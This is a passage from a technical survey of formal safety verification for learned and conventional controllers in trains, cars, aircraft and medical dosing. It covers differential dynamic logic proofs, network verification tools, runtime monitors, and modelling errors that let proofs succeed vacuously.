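The first condition is the loop invariant, and the third means that the test for accelerating fails. At 20 m/s with 125 m of track left, the train can still stop in 100 m, but it would need 130.75 m if it accelerated first. A network that accelerates there fails the check. The network's choice at that speed with 95 m left doesn't matter, because a train that obeys the envelope never reaches that state.

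The check covers one decision, but a network that passes is safe for any number of cycles because it takes only permitted actions, which preserve the invariant.

To turn this argument into a theorem, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program, its "nondeterministic mirror":

```
Mirror ≡ a⁺ := *; ?(a⁺ = g(x, v)); a := a⁺
```

The mirror program picks any number and discards the run unless the network would output that number. If no state violates the monitor, the theorem guarantees that `Init → [(Mirror; Plant)*] Safe` is true. This doesn't require analysing the mirror in KeYmaera X, which could not handle a large network.

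The theorem covers most common types of network. The accompanying tool, NCubeV, handles ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers can limit the check to the range of inputs on which they trained the network. The guarantee then still has no time limit, but it ends if the system leaves that range.

### Polynomial conditions

Standard tools for verifying neural networks accept only linear inequalities, but the train's conditions contain v². Mosaic first approximates the curves with straight lines. For instance, the braking distance v²/4 is always at least 7.5v − 56.25, a line that touches the curve at 15 m/s. Replacing the curve with this line gives a slightly larger set of states, so a network verified on the larger set is also verified on the invariant.

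Mosaic then divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap. For each region, it sends a standard tool one query covering all the forbidden outputs, so the tool doesn't have to analyse the same inputs again for each output. For one of the aircraft networks described below, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while a simple expansion of the formula could have produced 39 trillion.

Some of the tool's counterexamples come only from the approximation. Suppose the network accelerates when the speed is 20 m/s and 95 m remain. The straight-line approximation gives a braking distance of 93.75 m, so the tool reports an error. The true distance is 100 m, so the state is outside the invariant and the report is a false alarm.

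Mosaic removes false alarms with an exact solver. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so every counterexample lies in a region where the network reduces to one linear formula. The solver only has to check that formula together with the original polynomial conditions. The resulting problem has at most as many unknowns as the network has inputs, which is two for the train, however many neurons there are. Mosaic therefore reports a ReLU network as unsafe exactly when a real counterexample exists within the chosen ranges. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

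### Cruise control and the reachability tools

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on a cruise control similar to the one in Fulton and Platzer's first experiments, with a lead car that never changes speed. NCubeV took 87 seconds to find that a network with four layers of 64 neurons was unsafe. About 3% of the network's inputs led to forbidden actions, and some of those actions caused crashes in simulation.

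The researchers then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, it was safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and the relative speed was between −2 and 0.1. The paper gives no units, but the check covered gaps up to 100. NCubeV certified everything outside this unsafe region in 124 seconds, and an emergency-braking fallback can guard the region.

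The main alternative is reachability analysis, which starts from a set of states and repeatedly computes where the network and the physics could take the system next. Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on a tiny part of the same problem.

| Tool | Share of states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | 711 s | Safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR | 0.009% | – | No answer |
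| NCubeV | 100% of those it certified | 124 s | Safe for any length of time |

The 0.1 seconds that NNV covered is one control cycle. The researchers also tried to use NNV to show that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV could not represent the curved boundary, so they left out states close to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, even the original network then passed this check, although it was known to crash. Six general-purpose solvers each failed to give an answer within 12 hours.

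Much reachability work, including *Closing the Loop* (2026) on networks that control nonlinear systems, still covers only a fixed number of steps. But if the set of reachable states stops growing, it is an invariant, and a proof that it is safe has no time limit. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to certify cruise controllers, although their controllers have a special structure that makes the sets easier to compute.

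### Aircraft advisories and the meaning of a counterexample

Teuber and colleagues also checked neural networks that give vertical collision avoidance advice, as the ACAS X table does. Each network has 270 neurons and handles the situations that follow one advisory. The researchers used Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions as the envelope and considered every input within the chosen ranges for an intruder in level flight.

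| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
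| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

The times for the unsafe networks are for finding every counterexample region. Finding the first one took between 2 and 83 minutes. In one case, the network's instruction to the pilot changed from climb to descend, which led to an avoidable near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two safe results do not cover intruders that are climbing or descending, and a partial search found errors in those networks for such intruders. They also exclude the "clear of conflict" output, which gives the pilot no instruction.

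A counterexample is a state in the invariant where the network chooses an action outside the envelope. It does not always lead to a crash. The envelope may forbid a harmless action, or the system may never reach that state from a normal start. In the aircraft case, a later advisory might also correct the first one. The number of counterexample regions is also a poor measure of danger, because a region can be large or tiny.

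Counterexamples can reveal errors that testing misses. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

### One formula, three uses

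Prebet and colleagues used one controller monitor for their highway car in three ways:

| Use | When the check happens | If the network prefers a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding | Every cycle, for the chosen action | The fallback replaces the action |
| Filtering | Every cycle, for each available action | The car takes the best-scoring permitted action |
| Offline proof | Before deployment, for every state in the invariant | The proof fails, and engineers must change or guard the network |

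A proof in KeYmaera X shows that the envelope prevents collisions on a single lane for a trip of any length, whether the other car is ahead or behind. The proof allows the car's reaction time and braking strength to vary within limits. Another proof connects the network's three scores to the accelerations in the model. The offline check of the network covered only the case where the car follows another car.

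The network failed this check. NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, and the car could have avoided all of them by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made other cars brake hard more often during training. The new network completed 1,000 test runs behind braking cars without a crash. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind braking cars. So neither network has an offline safety proof, although the same formula had kept the first one from crashing when used at runtime.

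The researchers also found errors outside the networks. In the simulator's default settings, the "brake" command lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The researchers switched to direct commands before training their own networks. Otherwise, a network that chose "brake" in every dangerous state could have passed the offline check and still crashed the car.

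In 221 of the simulations with the second network, the car crashed despite braking fully, which the dL proof rules out. The researchers traced these crashes to the simulator, which calculated motion in time steps that were too coarse.

### Repairing a network that fails

Retraining a network to correct one error may introduce another, because it can change the network's behaviour everywhere. Kresse and colleagues' tool, ReachECO, changes only selected decisions in controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action per cell. When reachability analysis finds a possible accident, ReachECO looks for a safe alternative at that step. If there is none, it goes back one step at a time until it finds a step where a different action could have prevented the accident. It then changes the action in the affected cells and repeats the analysis.

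On the cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues compared this with repeated retraining guided by NCubeV. They gave both methods the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable.

| Method | Average time to a certified controller | Share of behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 s | 8% |
| NCubeV with retraining | 1,760 s | 48% |

The two methods repaired different kinds of controller, so the repair method alone doesn't explain the difference. A third method added a small corrective network and changed only 1.2% of the behaviour, but NCubeV could not verify the patched controller.

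A known invariant also makes ReachECO much faster. On a smaller version of the task, it took 163 seconds when it had to trace every unsafe state back through time, and 3 seconds when it was given the states from which failure was already unavoidable. A dL proof supplies this kind of information, because its invariant identifies states from which the fallback still works. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few variables, and they consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

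### Combining the two proofs in one theorem prover

VerSAILLE uses KeYmaera X for the physics and NCubeV for the network. The theorem that joins their results is proved on paper, so no program checks that the two tools were given matching formulas. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a language called Vehicle. Engineers write the network's specification once, and Vehicle translates it both for a network verifier and for any of four general-purpose theorem provers.

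Their largest example is a simulated medical device in which a network sets each dose of a drug. The main condition on the network is that the concentration already in the blood plus the peak the new dose would cause on its own must not exceed the safe limit. If the limit is 10 units and the blood contains 6, the new dose may add at most 4. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq shows that the concentration then stays within the limit after any number of doses, provided that each dose has peaked before the next one. The verifier Marabou confirmed that a trained network meets the condition.

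Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so an error in Marabou could still invalidate the result. Daggitt and colleagues expect future verifiers to produce proofs that Rocq can check. Vehicle also cannot yet use NCubeV, because the two do not support the same file standard. This rules out most dL envelopes for now, since their conditions contain polynomials.

### Checking a learned certificate during operation

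All these methods for unlimited time need an invariant. If nobody has derived one, a second neural network can learn a certificate, such as a barrier function B. B must be at least 0 in every initial state and negative in every unsafe state, and the controlled system must never cross from B ≥ 0 to B < 0. The states with B ≥ 0 then form an invariant. But a learned function may violate these conditions somewhere, so it must be verified before it can prove safety.

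In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify the certificate only in the states that the system could soon reach. At each step, their monitor calculates all of these states from the limits on the controller's commands, checks the certificate's rules there, and triggers a fail-safe response if a check fails. The monitor does not require knowledge of how the controller works.

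The period the monitor checks must include the time the check itself takes. If the system takes measurements every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs 5 seconds, the monitor must check the next 5.2 seconds. Of the extra 0.2 seconds, 0.1 covers the calculation and 0.1 covers the wait for the next result.

In a simulated satellite docking task, offline verification of a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours. The runtime monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It found errors in the certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

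Offline methods have also improved. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes barrier function certification as scalable. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes repairing a certificate locally when it is found to be wrong during operation.

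When a dL shield rejects an action, its invariant guarantees that the fallback still works in the model. An alarm from Henzinger and colleagues' monitor provides no such guarantee, because it means only that the certificate is wrong somewhere nearby. They acknowledge that the fail-safe may activate too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

### Choosing between a proof and a monitor

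Once an offline proof succeeds, the network controls the system without interruption, and no fallback reduces its performance. The proof also shows that a permitted action exists in every state the proof covers, because the network outputs one. This is useful for systems that have no obvious fallback, and for those with a continuous range of actions, which are hard to filter.

However, the proof covers only one finished network. After retraining, engineers can keep the dL proof but have to repeat the check on the network, which took hours for the highway car. A monitor needs no change after retraining, and it also protects the system during training, when the network changes too often for anyone to verify each version. The largest networks in Teuber and colleagues' study had 270 neurons, far fewer than a network that processes camera images would need. Their theorem also treats the network's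 arithmetic as exact, although real processors round. VeriPhy avoids that problem because its proofs assume nothing about the controller.

Neither shielding nor offline verification removes model–plant mismatch. If the model assumes dry rails, a train can overrun its limit on wet ones whether its network was verified offline or is shielded at runtime. A system needs a model monitor to detect the mismatch and a fallback to respond to it. These two already make up most of a shield, and adding the controller monitor requires only a short calculation per cycle. For most learned controllers, it therefore makes sense to keep the monitor and use offline verification mainly to find errors before deployment. The retrained cruise control needed its fallback only in one small region of the state space, which verification had identified in advance.

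## Cars: testing whether driving software fits a verified model

Engineers can find out how often a monitor would raise an alarm before they give it any control, by recording existing software as it runs and checking the recording against a verified model. Daisuke Ishii's *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* does this for Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars that is widely used in research and also runs on real vehicles.

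The controller in this study has no learned component. All the driving took place in simulators. Ishii checked the recordings afterwards, so there was no fallback controller to override the software.

### From driving software to a dL model

Autoware's planner produces a list of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. About every 0.03 seconds, the controller turns this list into a steering angle and an acceleration. It steers by pure pursuit, which picks a point ahead on the planned path and follows the circular arc that leads there. If the point is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the arc's curvature is 2y/(x² + y²). A point 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left gives an arc with a radius of about 50 m. A separate feedback controller sets the acceleration from current and past speed errors.

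Ishii first wrote a hybrid program that stays close to the software. Its equations contain sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, so Ishii used a simpler program for the proofs, adapted from Bohrer and colleagues' waypoint-following model. The simpler program needs no trigonometry because it describes the waypoint as seen from the car. Its controller may choose any curvature and acceleration that pass certain tests.

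Pure pursuit never drives all the way to the point it has picked, because it keeps picking new points further on. The verified model follows one waypoint until the car gets there, and treats the influence of later points as changes in curvature. Two tolerances define success. The car must come within ε of the waypoint's position, at a speed within ε_v of the waypoint's speed. The recordings have to satisfy three conditions:

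| Condition | Checked | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At the first step | The car's position, speed and steering satisfy the loop invariant |
| Steering | At every step | The car's current arc passes close enough to the waypoint |
| Speed | At every step | The acceleration is between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², and the speed is either in range or correctable before the waypoint |

With a tolerance of 0.2 m, the waypoint 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left allows any left-hand arc with a radius between about 42 and 63 m. For the speed condition, suppose a car on a straight road is moving at 10 m/s towards a waypoint with a specified speed of 8 m/s. If the tolerance is 0.8 m/s, the car may coast for another cycle as long as the waypoint is at least 8.0 m away. A tolerance of 0.2 m/s raises this distance to 11.4 m, because the car has to slow down more.

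Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove the same two properties that Bohrer and colleagues had proved for the original: the car stays within its strip and speed range, and it can reach the waypoint. A pen-and-paper proof also shows that if a run of the detailed program satisfies all three conditions, the simpler program can reproduce it. The detailed program is itself a model, so only the recordings can show whether the software behaves like it.

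### What the recordings showed

Ishii modified Autoware to publish the waypoint it was following, generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and ran them in two simulators. The simpler one moves the car using the same kind of equations as the detailed program, so it mainly tests the controller. The other, AWSIM, uses a game engine's physics. A script then cut the recordings into overlapping stretches. A new stretch began every 50 steps and lasted until the car reached or passed the waypoint it was following when the stretch began. This produced roughly 2,700 stretches from the simpler simulator and 2,000 from AWSIM.

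In each cell below, the first figure is for the simpler simulator and the second for AWSIM.

| Tolerances | Start condition failed | All conditions held, waypoint reached | Steering or speed failed, waypoint reached | Steering or speed failed, waypoint missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.4%, 11.2% | 83.9%, 77.3% | 1.1%, 1.2% | 5.7%, 10.3% |
| 0.05 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5%, 12.7% | 63.9%, 43.7% | 6.6%, 3.8% | 20.1%, 39.8% |
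| 0.8 m, 0.8 m/s | 9.5%, 11.4% | 84.9%, 80.7% | 1.8%, 2.3% | 3.8%, 5.6% |
| 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | 9.5%, 11.2% | 70.4%, 66.5% | 3.0%, 2.8% | 17.2%, 19.5% |
| 0.2 m, 3.2 m/s | 9.4%, 11.1% | 84.6%, 77.7% | 4.5%, 6.4% | 1.5%, 4.8% |

At every setting on both simulators, the car reached its waypoint whenever all three conditions held, as the safety theorem suggests it should. If the car draws level with its waypoint while the steering condition holds, it must be within ε of it, and the speed condition ensures that its speed is acceptable. The theorem does not guarantee that the car will draw level with its waypoint, and Ishii excluded stretches that ended too early to tell whether it would.

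The table combines failures of the steering and speed conditions, but the paper describes them separately. The steering condition tended to fail when the position tolerance was small, and the speed condition tended to fail when the speed tolerance was small or when both tolerances were large. One likely reason for the failures with large tolerances is that the speed must be right once the car is within ε of the waypoint, and the car gets there sooner when ε is larger. Some recorded accelerations reached 2.5 m/s², which exceeded the model's limit of 1.5 even though the controller's own settings should have capped them at 1. The start condition failed in about a tenth of stretches whatever the tolerances, so poor accuracy is probably not the main cause, and the paper doesn't identify another.

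Ishii concludes that Autoware is accurate to about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. These figures are the tolerances at which the model best matches the software, and the errors can be larger. With these tolerances, the conditions held on both simulators in more than 98% of the properly started stretches that reached their waypoint. At 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car still missed its waypoint in 5.7% of stretches on the simpler simulator and 10.3% on AWSIM.

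The percentages also leave out some of the situations the software handled worst. Planning or control failures prevented 7 tasks on the simpler simulator and 19 on AWSIM from producing recordings. Runs tended to fail on curves with a radius below 5 m, for reasons Ishii could not determine.

A live monitor with tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s would have raised an alarm in 6.8% of stretches on the simpler simulator and 11.5% on AWSIM, in addition to the stretches that failed the start condition. The car still reached its waypoint in about one in six of the stretches with alarms on the simpler simulator and one in ten on AWSIM. Ishii considers the checks fast enough to run during driving, but leaves enforcement to future work. The model contains no other traffic, so collision avoidance would need a separate proof.

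### Rules for keeping a safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of traffic rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to rule out a collision, so RSS requires a self-driving car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

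For a car following another, the rule is a minimum distance. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's response time and A its maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car at no more than B. The safe distance is the following, or zero if the result is negative:

```
v_r·ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)
```

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time before braking. If both cars are moving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 56.5 m. When the gap is smaller than the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time.

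The rear driver cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 m less, and a rear car that followed the rule could still hit it. A driver who assumed the front car could stop instantly would have to stay 81.5 m behind, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set these limits.

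Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved in KeYmaera X that the rule prevents collisions in a dL model. Their loop invariant requires the rear car's stopping point to be no further along the road than the front car's. They also covered two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. With the numbers above, those cars need to start 163 m apart. (The paper's printed formula for cars driving in the same direction leaves out the ρ² in the acceleration term.)

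A second pair of theorems shows that the distances are no larger than necessary. If the cars start even slightly closer than the safe distance, at least one run permitted by the rules ends in a collision. The proofs cover only motion along the road. Sideways motion is harder because a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping in between, and Strauss and Mitsch leave it to future work.

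### Using a monitor to judge tests

The RSS model is a control envelope, so it leaves some choices to the programmer, who must fix the acceleration, the length of each cycle, the number of cycles, and what to do when the gap is exactly the safe distance. One program *refines* another if it can reach only states that the other can also reach, so the other's safety proof applies to it too. For example, Strauss and Mitsch prove that a controller that always picks full acceleration for the rear car and full braking for the front car refines the part of the envelope that applies at a safe distance.

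They then translate such programs into Python. A proof on paper shows that the Python version reaches only states that the original can reach, assuming Python's numbers are exact. In practice Python rounds numbers, a problem that VeriPhy solved with interval arithmetic. The translation covers assignments, if-statements and loops, but not differential equations, so a test program must calculate the motion another way, for example from a formula for the solution.

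Refinement is useful even when nobody has proved the model safe. Any run of the refined program that ends in a crash is also a possible run of the model, so testers can find errors in the model by running the program.

To learn from a crash, testers need to know whether the controller broke the model's rules or the rules were wrong. Strauss and Mitsch use a ModelPlex monitor as the test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the outcome is correct. If the monitor raises an alarm before the crash, the controller did something the model forbids. If the cars collide without an alarm, the model is faulty. When the monitor checks only control decisions, a collision without an alarm may also mean that the simulated cars moved differently from the modelled ones.

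In one test, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for a cycle after it should have started to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when braking would still have prevented a crash, and identified the rule the controller had broken. Another test used a correct controller to compare assumed response times (ρ) for cars driving towards each other. The cars stopped much closer together with ρ = 1 than with ρ = 6, because a longer assumed response time makes them start braking earlier. The researchers chose these individual scenarios themselves and give no failure rates. They suggest adding an automatic search for scenarios that cause failures.

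### An obstacle that moves out of the way

A controller can obey a proved model and still crash if the proof succeeded for the wrong reason. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this happens. The example is a car that must stop for stationary obstacles in its lane. Members of the same group had presented dL models and proofs for this kind of driving feature in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022).

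In the first faulty model, x is the car's position, v its speed and o the obstacle's position. With shorter variable names, each cycle consists of:

```
Env     ≡  o := *; ?(o − x ≥ v²/(2b))
Request ≡  a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)
Ctrl    ≡  if not (o − x ≥ vT + AT²/2) then a := −B
Plant   ≡  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
Safe    ≡  x ≤ o
```

The first line sets the obstacle's position and discards every run in which the car could not stop in time by braking at b. This assumption looks reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the car. The second line represents the ordinary driving software requesting an acceleration. The third line is the safety controller, which has a serious mistake: it checks that the car will not pass the obstacle during the coming cycle, but does not account for the distance the car will need to stop afterwards.

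Suppose the car is standing 1 m from the obstacle, with T = 1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². The safety controller requires a gap of at least 1 m, so it allows the request. One second later the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², but it has only 0.1 m left. To avoid a crash, it would have to brake at more than 16 m/s².

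The proof still succeeds with the loop invariant x ≤ o. At the start of the next cycle, the first line sets the obstacle's position again and accepts only positions of 1.44 m or more. The model therefore discards the run in which the obstacle stays at 1 m and the car hits it, leaving only runs in which the obstacle has moved out of the way. The mistake is placing the assumption inside the loop, where it applies again after the car's own acceleration has made it false. If the modeller had assumed a sufficient gap only at the start and then kept the obstacle still, the proof would have failed.

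The faulty model meets all four of the proof obligations used for the train, so they do not expose this error. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore add another condition:

```
Inv ∧ o₁ ≥ o  →  ⟨Env⟩ (o = o₁)
```

The model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is or move further away in every state that satisfies the invariant. The invariant x ≤ o fails this check because it holds when the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, a state in which the model doesn't allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The stronger invariant o − x ≥ v²/(2b) passes, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the safety proof now correctly fails. A correct controller adds the braking distance to its test, as the train's does, and would not let the car in the example accelerate unless it had at least 1.67 m available.

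Platzer and Quesel's train model avoids the problem because they based its invariant on whether the train can still be controlled safely. The problem also occurs in reactive synthesis, which generates controllers automatically from specifications. If a specification requires safety only while some assumption holds, a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption false.

### A controller that the proof does not need

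In the second faulty model, the safety controller is the same, but the driving software may only request accelerations that satisfy another condition:

```
vT + aT²/2 ≤ v²/(2b)
```

The car then never travels further in one cycle than its braking distance, and the first line of the model ensures that the obstacle is at least that far away. No collision is possible whatever the safety controller does, so we learn nothing about the controller from the proof. As printed, the model also prevents the car from ever moving, because the car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

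Selvaraj and colleagues check for this error by deleting the safety controller and trying the proof again. If every cycle still preserves the invariant, the original proof did not depend on the controller. They also give a more detailed condition that helps locate the assumption responsible. Proving that the model has at least one safe run would not expose the error, since standing still is a safe run.

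The table compares the two faulty models with a corrected one, whose safety controller takes the braking distance into account.

| Model | Invariant | Safety proof | Passes the added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First faulty model | x ≤ o | Succeeds | No |
| First faulty model | The car can still stop | Fails | – |
| Second faulty model | x ≤ o | Succeeds | No |
| Corrected model | x ≤ o | Succeeds | No |
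| Corrected model | The car can still stop | Succeeds | Yes |

With the weak invariant, the safety proof succeeds for all three models, so it cannot distinguish the correct safety controller from the faulty one.

Monitors do not make up for an empty proof. A controller monitor derived from the first faulty model would allow the acceleration of 1.8 m/s², because the model permits it. A model monitor would detect that the obstacle had not moved, but only when the car was 0.1 m away and could no longer stop. For the second model, Selvaraj and colleagues instead expect the fallback to brake when nothing is wrong.

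In *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) look for such errors in the finished proof. Their method labels every assumption, test and assignment in a model and tracks which of them each proof step uses. It then marks each one as necessary, open to weakening or removable. They prove that the method can analyse any provable dL formula and that its suggested changes keep the formula true, but they had not yet implemented it.

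The paper's example is a skydiver who may keep the parachute closed only above 100 m and below a certain speed. The proof concerns only the landing speed and never uses the height limit, so the method marks that limit as removable. The paper also lists the speed limit as removable, which cannot be right for the model as printed. With both limits removed, the skydiver could fall to the ground with the parachute closed and land far above the permitted speed.

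Dotzel and colleagues say their method finds both errors that Selvaraj and colleagues describe. It should be able to expose one of them, a safety controller that the proof does not need. The other, an obstacle that moves away, looks harder to detect this way, because the proof in that case relies on the misplaced assumption to guarantee enough room to stop when the controller brakes.
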